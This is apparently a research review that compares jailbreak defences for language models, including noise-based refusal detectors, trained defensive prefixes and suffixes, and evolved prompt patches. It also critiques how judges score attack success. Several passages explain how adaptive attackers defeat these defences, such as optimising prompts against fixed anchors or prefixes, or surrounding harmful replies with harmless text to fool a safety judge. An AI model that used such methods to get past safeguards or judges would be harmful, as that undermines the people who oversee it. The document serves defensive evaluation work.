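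The lowest range also contains fewer complete refusals than its label suggests. If every reply in that range scored 0, the overall average could be no higher than 4.30, even if every reply in the other two ranges had the highest possible score. To reach 4.49 with whole-number scores, at least about a fifth of the replies in the lowest range must have scored 1 or 2. If the other ranges average 5 and 9, which is more realistic, the lowest range averages about 1.8, close to its maximum. Many of the "refusals or near-refusals" were therefore probably evasive or very weak answers.

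On benign prompts, the model gave a normal response 87.8% of the time, within 1.1 percentage points of the rate without a defence. The rule therefore interfered little with ordinary use, even though the search had not measured this effect.

Kaška chose Gemma 3 12B as the judge because it agreed best with human raters. He used it both to guide the search and to score the final tests, which could have made the rule look better than it is. A search that tries many rules against one judge may favour rules whose replies the judge happens to score too low. Scoring the final replies with a second judge would show whether this happened.

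In the thesis, a rule trained on a single model also worked on models with very different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. An inserted symbol changes how the surrounding text splits, and the split differs between models, so the rule probably doesn't depend on producing particular tokens. The thesis also reports that the dataset a malicious request came from predicted an attack's success better than the attack technique did. So the 22 techniques are less varied evidence than they appear, and the results might differ with other requests.

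### Random dropping as a baseline

Kaška compared his rule with Llama Guard, with a handwritten instruction called Goal Prioritization, and with RA-LLM. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, designed RA-LLM to look for refusals directly. It first sends the original prompt to the model and rejects the prompt if the reply contains a stock refusal phrase. Otherwise it makes several copies of the prompt, randomly deletes a share p of the tokens from each, and generates only the first few tokens of each reply. If more than a share t of these replies contain a refusal phrase, RA-LLM rejects the prompt. If not, it returns the reply to the original prompt.

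A low t lets a few refusals block an attack that would pass a majority vote. But Cao and colleagues advise against setting t to zero, because deletion can also spoil an ordinary question. In their example, "Do you like apples?" may lose the word "like", and the model may then apologise for being unable to answer.

They report that RA-LLM cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to around 10% or less. Their theorem provides little support for this result. It requires that the deletion could remove every token the attacker added, which for a request of N tokens and an attack of M tokens means

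N ≥ M(1 − p) / p.

With p = 0.3 and a 20-token suffix, the request must have at least 47 tokens. Even then, the chance of deleting exactly the 20 suffix tokens is less than one in ten quadrillion, and the theorem does not cover deleting only some of them. If RA-LLM works against such suffixes, it must be because deleting part of the suffix is enough to stop the attack.

To compare the defences, Kaška calculated a score for every pairing of a model with an attack:

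S = (fall in the harm score) + (change in the benign-response score).

His rule had the highest S in 73.4% of the pairings, RA-LLM in 23.5%, Goal Prioritization in 3.0%, and Llama Guard in fewer than 0.1%. The score gives equal weight to a point of harm prevented and a point of usefulness lost. With the averages Reš and colleagues report, Llama Guard's S is 5.35 − 7.52 = −2.17, because the filter reduced usefulness more than it reduced harm. The count of wins also doesn't show the margins, so RA-LLM may have lost many pairings narrowly.

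The comparison with RA-LLM can't show whether the learned positions and symbols matter, because RA-LLM deletes tokens instead of inserting them. Kaška's conference paper doesn't compare the learned insertions with the same number of randomly placed characters, and the abstract of his thesis doesn't mention such a comparison.

He also did not evaluate adaptive attacks, so he describes the rule as a practical mitigation rather than a complete solution. A fixed rule may be easier to attack than random changes. An attacker who knows the rule can apply it to each draft of a jailbreak and see exactly what the model will receive, whereas SmoothLLM alters the same draft differently every time.

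### Adding text that makes refusal more likely

A developer could also protect the detective-novel assistant by adding "Do not give away endings" after every message. If a reader had asked it to play a retired inspector, the role-play and its reason for naming the murderer would still be in the prompt. Added text can work without disrupting the jailbreak, but it has to influence the model more than the jailbreak does. It can also make a model refuse requests it would have answered even without a jailbreak, in which case the defence has created a refusal instead of restoring one.

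Early versions used the same kind of search as GCG, but chose tokens that made a refusal more likely. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, trained a 15-token prefix (PAT) together with a 20-token attack string. The search alternately improved the attack against the current prefix and the prefix against the current attack. With L as the negative log-probability of a desired reply, the prefix minimises

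λ × L(correct answer to a benign question) + (1 − λ) × L(refusal of the attacked request).

A smaller λ gives more protection but makes the model less useful. On Vicuna-7B, the prefix reduced the average attack success rate over five attacks from 70.8% to 1.8%. Another prefix, trained on two Vicuna models, reduced PAIR's success rate from 63% to 5% on GPT-3.5 and from 34% to 2% on GPT-4. Like the suffixes, the trained prefix is an unreadable string.

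Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, trained a 20-token suffix (RPO) on Llama 2 against GCG, PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks. Every 50 steps, they selected the attack that was then most effective for each request. On JailbreakBench, the suffix cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 16% on Vicuna and from 50% to 6% on GPT-4.

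The same suffix reduced attack success much less on HarmBench, a benchmark with more varied requests. PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%, even though the training had included PAIR. Handwritten jailbreaks, also part of the training, still succeeded in 70% of attempts on Vicuna, down from 79% without the suffix. Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical lower bound on how well RPO works against unfamiliar attacks. As printed, the bound rises when a new attack is more likely to be stronger than the training attacks, which is the opposite of what they say in their explanation.

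They argue that the suffix strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse rather than adding a new one. They trained it only on harmful requests, yet they saw no unnecessary refusals of benign prompts. They also found the suffix easier to optimise than a GCG suffix, with about an eighth of the computation. They suggest that Vicuna's weak safety training explains the poor result against handwritten jailbreaks.

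Tests of Self-Reminder, a handwritten instruction to behave responsibly, support the same conclusion. Mo and colleagues found that it cut the average ASR on Llama 2 from 32.6% to 1.4% but had no effect on Vicuna-7B. The Vicuna result may be unreliable, because all five attacks had exactly the same success rate with and without the reminder, which would be surprising even for a useless defence.

### Evolving a readable instruction

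Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, looked for defensive text that a person could read. They took their search method, a hierarchical genetic algorithm, from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves handwritten jailbreak prompts. The search starts with one defensive sentence or paragraph, asks a language model to write variations, and scores each patch P as

a × log Pr(refusal | jailbreak + P) + b × log Pr(helpful answer | benign prompt + P),

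where a and b set the balance between safety and usefulness. It then improves the best patches at two levels. At the word level, it replaces words with synonyms. At the paragraph level, it exchanges sentences between patches and has the language model revise them.

The patch for Mistral 7B contains an instruction to begin the reply with "I'm sorry" if the request "relates to defective components". The odd phrase probably comes from replacing words in an instruction about harmful content. The patch reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 98.5% to 2.0%. Since Mistral had almost no resistance to these attacks, an explicit instruction to refuse may have been necessary. The instruction would also mislead a keyword judge whenever the model apologised and then complied.

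The patch for Llama 2 is stranger: "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." It doesn't mention safety or refusal, but it cut the average ASR from 51.5% to 3.8%. Xiong and colleagues call it a gentle reminder, although, read literally, it encourages the model to comply. The patch might instead work by disruption. An attack built against the undefended model comes immediately before the reply, and the patch puts another sentence between them. Replacing the patch with an unrelated sentence of the same length would help to test this. If that worked as well, the content of the patch would matter little, and Llama 2 would be refusing because the attack no longer fitted the prompt.

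The effect on ordinary requests varied between models and between runs. On AlpacaEval, Mistral's win rate dropped from 90.3% to 75.1%. Llama 2's rose slightly, from 81.4% to 83.0%, but that figure comes from the best of three patches that the search produced from different starting texts. The other two lowered it to 74.6% and 70.7%, so the lack of a drop was partly luck.

### When the attacker can target the added text

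The results change considerably when attackers build their prompts with the defence in place. The next table gives the ASR in per cent, with "fixed" meaning attacks built without the defence. The PAT figures come from Mo and colleagues, and the others from Xiong and colleagues.

| Defence and model | Attack | No defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, Vicuna-7B | GCG | 92 | 1 | 23 |
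| PAT, Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN | 72 | 5 | 37 |
| PAT, Vicuna-7B | PAIR | 79 | 1 | 21 |
| RPO, Llama 2 | GCG | 55 | 19 | 92 |
| Defensive Prompt Patch, Llama 2 | GCG | 55 | 4 | 12 |
| Defensive Prompt Patch, Mistral | GCG | 99 | 2 | 39 |
| Defensive Prompt Patch, Mistral | PAIR | 100 | 4 | 84 |

Most of the defences still helped, but the rates were no longer near zero. The patch for Mistral stopped only about one in six adaptive PAIR attacks. PAIR can keep revising its prompt against a fixed patch.

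The RPO result is worse than having no defence, and it contradicts the original evaluation. Zhou and colleagues reported that 500 steps of GCG generally could not break their suffix, and measured an adaptive ASR of 0% on Llama 2. Xiong and colleagues also set GCG to 500 steps and used a suffix that RPO's developers had released for Llama 2, but GCG succeeded in 92% of attempts. The original test may have used a much weaker attack, since GCG succeeded in only 2% of attempts on undefended Llama 2 in that evaluation, compared with 55% in Xiong and colleagues' evaluation. An unreadable suffix might also give GCG something to exploit, since the suffix and GCG's attack string are both sequences of tokens with finely tuned effects, but neither evaluation tested this.

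Placement also affected the result. Xiong and colleagues trained three patches to go before the prompt and three to go after it on Llama 2. Fixed GCG attacks had fairly close average success rates of 13% against prefixes and 6% against suffixes, but adaptive GCG succeeded in 57% of attempts against prefixes and only 15% against suffixes. An attacker can tune the text that follows a prefix to counteract it, but has to weaken a suffix with text that comes before it.

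## Searching for a change that makes the model refuse

A patch or suffix that a defender adds to every prompt gives attackers a fixed target. After mapping the effects of noise, Lin and colleagues built a detector that instead runs a new search for each prompt. It tries different ways of adding noise to the prompt's embeddings, one at a time, until the model refuses or the search budget runs out. If the model refuses, the detector blocks the prompt. Otherwise, it discards the altered versions and the model answers the original.

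An ordinary user who gets past the detector therefore receives a normal answer, whereas SmoothLLM always returns a reply to a damaged prompt.

### How the search works

The detector alters the token at the end of the prompt's final word, along with some tokens it picks at random. Noise in the last token had produced the most refusals in the noise map, and random tokens are easy to choose because no second model has to find the harmful or fictional words. The search has two stages:

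1. The detector takes an "anchor", an embedding that often turned up in earlier successes on the same model, and moves the chosen token towards it in four steps. After each step, it checks whether the model refuses. It then tries the next anchor.
2. If no anchor brings a refusal, the detector picks a noise strength at random between −30 and +30 and adds the noise to one randomly chosen dimension. Whenever the reply is gibberish, it narrows the range. It continues until the model refuses or the budget runs out.

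If e is the token's embedding, a is the anchor and the steps are equal, the first stage tries

e(j) = e + (j/4) × (a − e), for j = 1, 2, 3, 4.

At j = 4, the anchor has replaced the token. One of the anchors for Qwen2.5 is "aquarium", so the fourth try on "Who is the murderer in this novel" would give the model "Who is the murderer in this aquarium". The first three tries lie between the two words and don't match any text a user could type.

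The first stage lasts about 16 tries, which would fit four anchors with four steps each. The share of jailbreak prompts detected rises steeply during this stage, reaches about 90% after 50 tries, and is higher still after 300. Lin and colleagues don't state which budget they used for their main results, or what rule they used to classify a reply as a refusal.

### Where the anchors come from

To find the anchors, Lin and colleagues took 30 jailbreak prompts, six from each of five attacks, and tried the full range of noise strengths on each. This gave them about 1,000 altered embeddings that made the model refuse. For each one, they then found the token in the model's vocabulary with the closest embedding.

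In some cases the closest token was still the original, usually because the noise was weak. In most of the others, it was one of a few tokens. For Llama 2 and Vicuna, which share a tokenizer, "oH" accounted for 52% of cases, "wohl" for 27% and "irement" for 11%, for a total of 90%. For Qwen2.5, "aquarium" accounted for 59%, and the top three tokens covered 87%. None of these tokens has an obvious connection with harm or refusal. The percentages probably leave out cases where the token hadn't changed, since the listed tokens and a small "others" category add up to 100%.

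Lin and colleagues conclude that the embedding space has sensitive directions, along which a model is especially likely to refuse. But they counted only the noise that made the model refuse. Strong noise may push an embedding closest to the same few tokens whether or not the model refuses, because of how the vocabulary is laid out. If the noise that didn't cause a refusal also clustered around "oH" and "aquarium", the anchors would have no special link to refusals. Counting those failures in the same scans would settle this.

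The steep rise in detection during the guided stage is better evidence for the anchors, but it isn't conclusive either. Any search finds the easy prompts first, so its detection rate rises fastest at the start.

A defender has to find the anchors only once for each model, which takes about 30 hours on a single graphics card. The anchors may also work on related models. The detector had a defence success rate of 87% on Qwen3-8B when it used the anchors found for Qwen2.5-7B.

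### Detection rates and what follows from them

Lin and colleagues tested the detector on prompts that had already jailbroken each model and measured its false alarms on the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval and IFEval. All figures are percentages.

| | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG detected | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| PAIR detected | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Random search detected | 88 | 100 | 98 |
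| Few-shot (I-FSJ) detected | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo detected | 65 | 68 | 52 |
| False alarms, AlpacaEval | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| False alarms, IFEval | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Four of the attacks rarely got past the detector, while AutoDAN-Turbo did so between a third and a half of the time. The figure for PAIR on Llama 2 is puzzling, because in the same paper PAIR had a 0% success rate on that model without a defence, which leaves no successful prompts to detect. Lin and colleagues used two sets of harmful requests, so the prompts tested here may have come from one set and the 0% from the other.

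The paper also reports the ASR with the detector in place, and these figures follow directly from the detection rates. A jailbreak gets through only if it works on the undefended model and the detector misses it, so

ASR with the detector = ASR without it × (1 − detection rate).

For AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen2.5, this gives 60% × (1 − 0.52) = 29%, which matches the reported ASR. The formula also reproduces every other ASR in the comparison, so the two tables report the same result. On a model that is hard to attack, the ASR can also make the detector look better than it is. With the detector, AutoDAN-Turbo's ASR was 10% on Llama 2 and 26% on Vicuna, but the detector caught almost the same share of the working prompts on both. Llama 2's ASR was lower mainly because only 31% of the attacks worked on it without the detector, compared with 75% on Vicuna.

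Searching for a refusal is not always better than rewriting the prompt. The detector did better than the rewriting defence DR-Smoothing on Qwen2.5, where Lin and colleagues measured an AutoDAN-Turbo success rate of 38% with the best version of DR-Smoothing. On Llama 2 the detector did worse, with a rate of 10% compared with 1% for DR-Smoothing. The comparison is reasonably fair because both papers give the same undefended rates for these two models.

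Lin and colleagues also compared the detector with two safety classifiers. Llama Guard 3 caught 18% to 49% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts across the three models, fewer than the detector caught on each. GuardReasoner, which generates written reasoning before its verdict, caught 76% on Vicuna, 68% on Llama 2 and 65% on Qwen2.5, matching or beating the noise search. But it flagged 38% of the harmless AlpacaEval prompts.

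The low false-alarm rates are the detector's most impressive result. With a budget of 50 tries, a 2% false-alarm rate would mean about one refusal in every 2,500 tries on benign prompts. Noise of this kind evidently doesn't make a model refuse at random, at least on innocuous topics. Requests on sensitive topics could be different. Chao and colleagues wrote 100 benign requests on the same subjects as their harmful ones, and Llama 2 refused more than 60% of them with no defence in place. It may be close enough to refusing many of the others that a search would find a change that makes it refuse.

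### A suitable noise "always" exists, but the search misses half

Lin and colleagues say they can always find a noise that makes the model refuse a jailbreak prompt, but the detector missed 48% of the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts on Qwen2.5.

The detector's smaller budget could explain this. If just one of the 1,201 strengths in a full scan made the model refuse, 50 random picks would find it about 4% of the time, and 300 picks about 22%.

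The scans also covered few prompts. If the 30 used to find the anchors are typical, the word "always" is based on about six AutoDAN-Turbo prompts per model. Six successes could easily occur even if a minority of prompts never bring a refusal. Finding one refusal is also a weak test, because a scan of 1,201 tries gives a model many chances to refuse by luck.

The scans found no refusals for benign prompts, but the search did find some, which caused false alarms. On Llama 2, a 2% false alarm rate on IFEval's 541 prompts means that the search found a refusal for about 11 of them.

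The prompts that the detector misses count against the idea that jailbreak prompts are inherently fragile. When it misses an AutoDAN-Turbo prompt, no change tried within the budget has made the model refuse, including changes along the directions that had worked best on other prompts. If jailbreaks are pictured as small pockets surrounded by refusals, these prompts either sit in much larger pockets or have few refusals around them.

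### Transfer to closed models

A defender can't add noise to the embeddings of a model that is available only through an online interface. Lin and colleagues instead search on an open model and convert each successful embedding to the nearest token, and then to a word. They replace the original word in the prompt with this one and send the result to the closed model. If the closed model refuses, they flag the original prompt.

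A single replacement rarely worked. They then kept searching after the first success, took several nearby tokens for each altered embedding, and flagged the prompt if the closed model refused any resulting version. The table gives detection rates as percentages.

| Closed model | Attack | One version | Many versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | PAIR | 33 | 71 |
| GPT-4.1 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 18 | 56 |
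| Gemini 2.5 | PAIR | 27 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 22 | 76 |

Replacing a few words made each of the two models refuse more than half of the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts, which had originally got harmful answers. This is the detector's most direct evidence about changes to a prompt's text. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better replacements and how much from sending more of them. Lin and colleagues report false alarms only for the version that works on embeddings, but sending a closed model many altered versions of a harmless question gives it many more chances to refuse.

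Converting the noise to words and sending the prompts back to the open model used for the search raised detection of AutoDAN-Turbo from 65% to 75% on Vicuna, from 68% to 85% on Llama 2 and from 52% to 71% on Qwen2.5. This is odd because the conversion needs a successful noise to start from, and the original search had found none for many of these prompts. The longer search may have found some. Alternatively, the higher rates may cover only prompts for which the original search had succeeded, in which case the 71% on Qwen2.5 would be 71% of the 52% detected with the noise itself. For GCG, PAIR and the few-shot attack, the conversion mostly lowered detection, for example from 100% to 72% for PAIR on Vicuna.

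### When the attacker works against the detector

Lin and colleagues ran PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo directly against the defended models, so that the attacks could revise their prompts until one succeeded. Each cell shows two attack success rates (ASR) in per cent, first for prompts built against the undefended model and then for the adaptive attack.

| Defence and attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
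|---|---|---|---|
| Noise search, PAIR | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 4 |
| Noise search, AutoDAN-Turbo | 26 → 33 | 10 → 17 | 29 → 30 |
| SmoothLLM, AutoDAN-Turbo | 52 → 52 | 24 → 28 | 53 → 49 |

The detector resisted PAIR well. It has an advantage over a majority vote here because an attacker must find a prompt that the model answers under every change the detector tries, not just half of them. Against adaptive AutoDAN-Turbo, the attack success rate on Llama 2 was more than half of the 31% measured without the defence, and on Qwen2.5 it was 30%, compared with 60% without the defence.

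The adaptive attack seems to have been weak on Qwen2.5. It did worse against SmoothLLM than the fixed prompts did, even though an adaptive attacker could have used those same prompts. The increase of one percentage point against the detector is therefore little evidence that the detector resists adaptive attacks on that model.

Both of these attacks use only the model's replies. Lin and colleagues didn't adapt GCG, random search or the few-shot attack to the defence, and they didn't ask people to try to break it. GCG can't take gradients through the detector's yes-or-no verdict, just as it can't through SmoothLLM's vote, but an attacker with the model's weights wouldn't need to differentiate the whole search. The anchors are fixed for each model, so the attacker could work out most of the first-stage changes in advance and optimise a prompt to still work after them. The random stage would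 be harder to anticipate.

### What the search adds to random noise

The simplest comparison is with RESTA, the random-noise defence from *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. RESTA makes ten copies of the embedded prompt and adds independent random noise to every token the user wrote. The model predicts the first token of the reply from each copy, and generation continues on all the copies from the most common prediction. After 20 tokens, RESTA drops the noisy copies and the model finishes the reply from the original prompt. The paper argues that a reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

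They tried several kinds of noise. Against PAIR, the best results came from stretching or shrinking each embedding without changing its direction:

e′ = e + z × e/‖e‖,

where ‖e‖ is the length of the embedding and z is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They expected the direction to carry much of the token's meaning.

Even without optimisation, random embedding noise was much more effective than random character changes. With character changes in place of embedding noise, RESTA's voting method let PAIR succeed in 63% of attempts on Vicuna-13B, compared with 30% for embedding noise at σ = 1. For GCG, the rates were 44% and 2%. So part of the noise search's advantage over SmoothLLM probably comes from altering embeddings, not from optimising the noise.

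Lin and colleagues give these ASR figures for the two embedding methods on Vicuna-13B:

| Attack | RESTA | Noise search |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2 | 1 |
| PAIR | 30 | 0 |
| Random search | 44 | 11 |
| Few-shot (I-FSJ) | 35 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 44 | 26 |

The gap for PAIR between the undefended rate and RESTA's rate is slightly too large, because the two appear to use different denominators. RESTA's 30% matches the figure in the original paper, which tested 82 prompts, 69 of which worked without a defence. The 69% undefended rate that Lin and colleagues list appears to count the same 69 successes out of 100 requests. Out of 100, RESTA's rate would be about 25%.

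The 25-point gap is still large, but optimisation is only one difference between the methods. RESTA follows the most common choice among ten noisy copies, while the detector needs just one refusal in possibly dozens of tries. If each try had a one in ten chance of a refusal, a majority vote would almost never block the prompt, but 50 tries would produce at least one refusal 99.5% of the time. The any-refusal rule could therefore account for most of the gap even if the detector chose all its noise at random.

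An earlier detector, which Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, describe, shows how far random noise can go with a different rule. It first samples several replies to the unaltered prompt and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals. If not, it adds the same small random vector to every token's embedding, samples more replies, and measures how much the refusal rate changes. It repeats this with other random vectors and combines the changes into an estimate of the gradient,

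g = Σ [(f(e + μu(i)) − f(e)) / μ] × u(i),

where f is the share of replies that are not refusals, u(i) is a random vector and μ sets the size of the noise. If g is longer than a chosen threshold, the detector rejects the prompt. The defender sets the threshold on benign prompts, for example so that the detector rejects no more than 5% of them.

On Vicuna-7B, Gradient Cuff cut the average ASR over six attacks from 76.7% to 25.7%. This shows that jailbreak prompts are less stable than benign ones under random noise, which supports the basic idea behind the noise search without relying on anchors. The figures can't be used to rank the two detectors, because the noise-search paper used different attacks and a different model.

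The calibration step also suggests a fairer way to compare detectors. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2025) treats jailbreak detection as a statistical test and describes the usual ways to score one, such as the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. For the noise search, the budget works much like a threshold, because more tries can only raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Lin and colleagues plot how detection grows with the budget but not how false alarms do, so a defender can't tell from their results how many more false alarms come with the extra detections.

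They test the search most directly by comparing how many tries it needed with how many brute force needed. The table gives the average number of tries.

| | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reach 90% of the final detection rate: noise search | 4.49 | 1.28 | 4.55 |
| To reach 90% of the final detection rate: brute force | 4.61 | 1.57 | 5.62 |
| To reach all of it: noise search | 10.50 | 2.65 | 18.00 |
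| To reach all of it: brute force | 19.67 | 5.68 | 29.12 |

For most jailbreak prompts that the detector catches, the search saves almost no tries. On Vicuna it needed 4.49, compared with 4.61 for brute force. The savings come from the hardest tenth of detections, which raise the overall averages to 10.5 tries for the search and 19.7 for brute force. The search therefore makes the detector faster on harder prompts, but the table provides no evidence that it finds refusals that brute force would miss.

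Two details make even the savings hard to interpret. The researchers' method appears in the table as "random search", so the version tested may leave out the anchor stage, in which case the table doesn't measure the value of anchors. The brute force in the table also can't be a fine scan upwards from −30, because the first 200 strengths in that scan lie in the range where gibberish dominates. A scan from zero would reach a strength of only about 0.2 in five tries. If noise that weak often made the model refuse, many of these prompts must have been close to a refusal already.

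Whichever version the table describes, the savings apply only to prompts that the detector flags. A benign prompt normally uses the whole budget, because the search stops early only when the model refuses.

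## Judging the reply and counting the cost to ordinary users

Every success rate for these defences depends on how a judge labels the model's replies. Suppose a defence alters 100 working jailbreak prompts, and a careful reader finds 40 refusals, 35 confused replies and 25 harmful answers. The defence has restored refusals in 40% of cases and stopped the attack in 75%. A judge that identifies harmful answers without error would report an attack success rate of 25%. A judge that counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a jailbreak would report 60%, because it would also count the confused replies.

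Now suppose the defender alters the prompts more heavily and gets 20 refusals, 75 confused replies and 5 harmful answers. The ASR falls to 5% under the first judge and rises to 80% under the second. The heavier changes stop more attacks but restore only half as many refusals, and neither ASR shows both effects.

The keyword rule that Robey and colleagues used for SmoothLLM made this mistake. They swapped 20% of the characters in a prompt that combined a request for a website that lets users cheat on exams with a GCG suffix. Llama 2 replied that the statement "is not factually coherent and does not make sense", and the rule scored this reply as a jailbreak. They call the value of q at which this starts to happen the "incoherency threshold" and advise keeping q below it.

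### Keywords, yes-or-no verdicts and graded scores

A keyword rule always gives the same result for the same reply, but that result depends on the list of keywords. For closed models, Robey and colleagues used a longer list from the GCG code, which includes "a bit unclear". A reply containing that phrase could therefore count as a jailbreak on Llama 2 and as a blocked attack on GPT-4. The longer list also contains "creativity", "awesome coffee" and "illegal", so a harmful answer that mentions in passing that the act is illegal would count as a success for the defence.

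A model judge classifies a reply as harmful or harmless, so it can detect an answer that apologises first and then complies. It can also label a confused reply harmless, but a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish that reply from a refusal. Even a perfect judge of this kind would therefore produce the 75% in the example, not the 40%.

Graded judges measure how far the model complied. StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores replies from 0 to 1. Researchers often need a yes-or-no result, and one common-sense choice is to count scores above 0.5 as harmful, but this discards detail. Kaška kept the detail by reporting how many replies fell into each part of his 0–10 scale. He chose his judge by comparing several open models on 1,104 examples that five people had rated independently.

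A graded harm score still doesn't count refusals. If the 25 harmful answers in the example score 10 and the other 75 replies score 0, the average is 2.5. The average would be the same if all 75 were refusals, because the AlcaTRAz scale also gives 0 to confused replies. To measure restored refusals, a judge needs a separate label for replies in which the model failed to understand the prompt.

### How judges' mistakes change the result

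Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open safety judges on 100 replies, half of which human annotators had labelled harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the replies in other styles, for example as a story, and used new human labels to check that the rewrites were as harmful as the originals. The table gives the judges' error rates in per cent.

| Judge | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged | Missed, story style | Flagged, story style |
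|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 22 | 36 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 10 | 70 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 18 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

Each percentage is based on 50 replies, so a difference of two points is a single reply. The larger changes are big enough to distort a comparison between defences. If h is the true share of harmful replies, a judge reports

ASR = h × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − h) × false-flag rate.

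In the example with 25 harmful answers, the HarmBench classifier would give an ASR of 0.25 × 0.88 + 0.75 × 0.22 = 38.5%. If the same replies were in story style, the ASR would drop by 12 points to 26.5% without any change in harm.

This could particularly affect tests of rewriting defences. A fluent jailbreak that sets up a story may get a reply in story form, while a summary that removes the story may get a plain reply. The judge would then make different kinds of mistakes before and after the defence. Text aimed at the judge can mislead it even more. Eiras and colleagues made WildGuard miss every harmful reply by surrounding each one with harmless text.

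The error rates in the table can't apply to every set of replies. Many studies report an ASR below 1%, which would be impossible if their judges wrongly flagged 12% of plain refusals. Harmless replies that engage with the topic are probably much harder to judge than plain refusals, and a defence changes the proportion of each.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked specifically at hard cases. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, including GCG and PAIR, and used StrongREJECT to pick out the replies that seemed harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these on a five-point scale. By the paper's counts, they considered only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches 78% to that number, but it also says that replies became rarer as the harm rating rose, so it has probably swapped the two percentages.)

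The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Their average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The paper gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

The test included only replies that StrongREJECT had already rated harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals. Other judges are likely to be misled by the same replies, so these figures don't mean that judges are close to useless on replies in general. The selection also left out any harmful replies that StrongREJECT had missed, so the study gives much better evidence about exaggerated attack success than about overlooked harm.

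The exaggeration was especially large for Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 versions of a prompt with random character changes. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for wrongly flagged replies and the lowest afterwards. The number of tries explains much of this. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will report at least one jailbreak in 100 tries for 63% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

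To correct the ASR, the researchers multiplied it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. This removes false successes but doesn't add the successes that the judge missed. In the example with the HarmBench classifier, the judge flags 22 of the 25 harmful answers, so the corrected ASR would be 22%, slightly below the true rate of 25%.

Best-of-N makes the same kind of random changes as SmoothLLM, so the replies it produces may resemble those of a defended model. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test models protected by paraphrasing or similar defences, and it did not directly measure how judges handle replies to prompts that a defender has altered. Combining several judges wouldn't necessarily fix their mistakes, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong. It would be safer for people to label a sample of replies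 from each defence as refusals, confused replies or harmful answers.

### What happens to ordinary answers

A defence that alters every prompt can also worsen answers for users who aren't attacking the model. Lin and colleagues compared defences on the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, where higher scores are better.

| Defence | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 53.2 | 68.7 |
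| SmoothLLM | 27.8 | 14.1 | 17.2 |
| RESTA | 50.3 | 48.9 | 59.6 |
| Erase-and-check | 49.0 | 38.8 | 52.5 |
| Noise search | 61.2 | 52.5 | 68.7 |

SmoothLLM more than halved the score on Vicuna and cut it by about three quarters on the other two models. RESTA reduced it much less, probably because it uses its noisy copies only for the first 20 tokens and then continues from the original prompt. The noise search had almost no effect on the score.

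Robey and colleagues describe SmoothLLM's loss of performance on ordinary tasks as modest, based partly on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Each PIQA question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. With 20 copies and patch changes at q = 5%, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% on Vicuna. With ten copies and swap changes, Llama 2 scored 62.1%, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing.

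They say that scores with and without the defence were particularly close on their other two question-answering tests, OpenBookQA and ToxiGen, but both tests leave little room for a decline. On ToxiGen, a yes-or-no test of recognising toxic text, the undefended models scored only 52% and 53%, which is close to guessing. On OpenBookQA, which offers four answers, swap changes at q = 5% lowered Llama 2's score from 33.8% to between 22.8% and 24.8%, which is no better than guessing.

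The PIQA results may also overstate how accurate SmoothLLM is for users. Accuracy rose with the number of copies, from 55.1% with two to 64.3% with 20 for Llama 2 with swap changes. On an ordinary question, SmoothLLM finds all the replies harmless and returns one at random, so extra copies shouldn't make that reply more accurate. The test presumably combined the answers from all the copies, which would not help a user who receives a single reply.

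### Why answering the original prompt helps

The noise search uses altered prompts only to decide whether the model should answer the original. An ordinary user therefore loses something only when the detector wrongly blocks the prompt. If a blocked prompt scores zero,

score with the detector = score without it × (1 − false-alarm rate).

On IFEval, which checks whether replies follow explicit instructions, Llama 2 scored 38.3% without a defence. With the detector's 2% false-alarm rate, the formula gives 37.5%, the score that Lin and colleagues report.

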